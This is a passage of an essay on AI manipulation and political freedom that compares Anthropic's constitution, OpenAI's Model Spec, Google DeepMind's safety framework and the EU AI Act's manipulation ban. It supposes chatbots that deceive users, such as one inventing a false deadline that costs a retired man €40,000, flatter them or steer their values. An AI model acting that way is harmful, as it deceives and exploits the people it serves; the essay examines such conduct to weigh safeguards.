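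The companies' own rules directly shape what the systems do. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may appeal to someone's emotions or interests if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses. According to the constitution, Claude is probably manipulating someone if it wouldn't be comfortable telling them how it is influencing them, or if it expects that they would be upset to find out.

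This would catch the first guard, who had to keep his diary hidden. It would be less effective against a system that mistook its own steering for helpful advice, because such a system would have nothing to be uncomfortable about. A person it had slowly persuaded might also not be upset to learn that it had steered them.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. That covers the librarian who leaves out books critical of the mayor. But a chatbot that tells a man what he wants to hear about his quarrel with his sister may have no agenda, which is perhaps why the Spec has a separate rule against sycophancy. Neither rule fits very well if a user's values drift over a year of individually harmless conversations.

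Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has included a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. Because the framework concerns what a model could do, it comes closest to the republican concern with unused power. But it does not protect one lonely person whose chatbot talks him out of his savings, because that harm is far too small to meet the threshold.

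All three companies wrote these rules themselves, judge their own compliance, and can change the rules. A consumer authority might punish a company for breaking a public promise, but the company could withdraw the promise first. The rules may make interference much less likely, which is what Carter would care about. For Pettit, they don't make people free, because the companies could still choose to interfere, just as the kind guard could after promising to stay kind.

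### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is a different kind of check, because the companies can't repeal it. Article 5(1)(a) has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The ban also applies to companies based outside the EU if they supply their systems there, which partly answers Hamilton's worry that multinational companies are beyond the reach of any one state.

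Suppose a chatbot that sells investments tells a retired man that an offer closes at midnight, when it has no closing date. He puts in €40,000 that he would otherwise have kept, and loses it. To show this was illegal, an authority would have to establish four things.

1. The system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The false deadline is deceptive.
2. The aim or the effect was to distort his behaviour materially. Either is enough, so the company can't defend itself just by saying that it didn't mean to.
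3. The technique appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision, and he made one that he wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The decision caused significant harm to him or someone else, or was reasonably likely to.

In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines explaining how it interprets these conditions. A system can meet the first condition by using tricks it learned in training, even if no human intended it to. Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its seriousness depends on factors such as how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The ban doesn't cover ordinary lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. The guidelines aren't binding, and final interpretation rests with the EU's Court of Justice.

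The fourth condition excludes most of the cases that make manipulation interesting to philosophers. If a chatbot had told the woman that the north door was locked, it would have deceived her and changed what she did, but she would have lost only a few minutes. The doctor's frightening story about strokes would probably be legal if a chatbot told it, since the pills are good for the patient. The third condition is hard to meet when someone's values change gradually, because there may be no particular decision to point to.

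| | What it covers | What it would miss | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Influence by illegitimate means, especially if Claude would want to hide it | Steering that the system mistakes for good advice | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Steering towards the assistant's own agenda, and flattery | Slow changes in values that serve no agenda | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Models that could manipulate people on a severe scale | Harm to individuals | Google DeepMind |
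| Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act | Manipulation that distorts a decision and does significant harm | Harmless or kindly meant manipulation, and slow changes in values | Public authorities, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

A ban with large fines reduces impunity, and anybody who thinks a company has broken it can complain to an authority. But people can complain only about what they notice. Jongepier and Klenk remark that in *Othello* Emilia finally exposes what Iago did, while few people online are in her position. The retired man may discover that the deadline was false, but he would be much less likely to discover that the chatbot had recommended its developer's funds to him slightly more often than it should have. To find that out, somebody would have to compare thousands of conversations held by the company.

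One remedy is to let public authorities look at the conversations and order changes, but this gives them power too. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit argue against a general version of this objection by Thomas Simpson. Republicans want the law to protect each individual securely, and they want the people, acting together, to control the state that makes the law. Simpson argues that a people able to control the state would dominate every individual in it. Whether or not he is right about states in general, an official who could tell a company what its chatbot must say about the government would be more worrying than the company. It would be safer to let one body inspect the system and publish what it finds, and to let a court decide whether the company has to stop.
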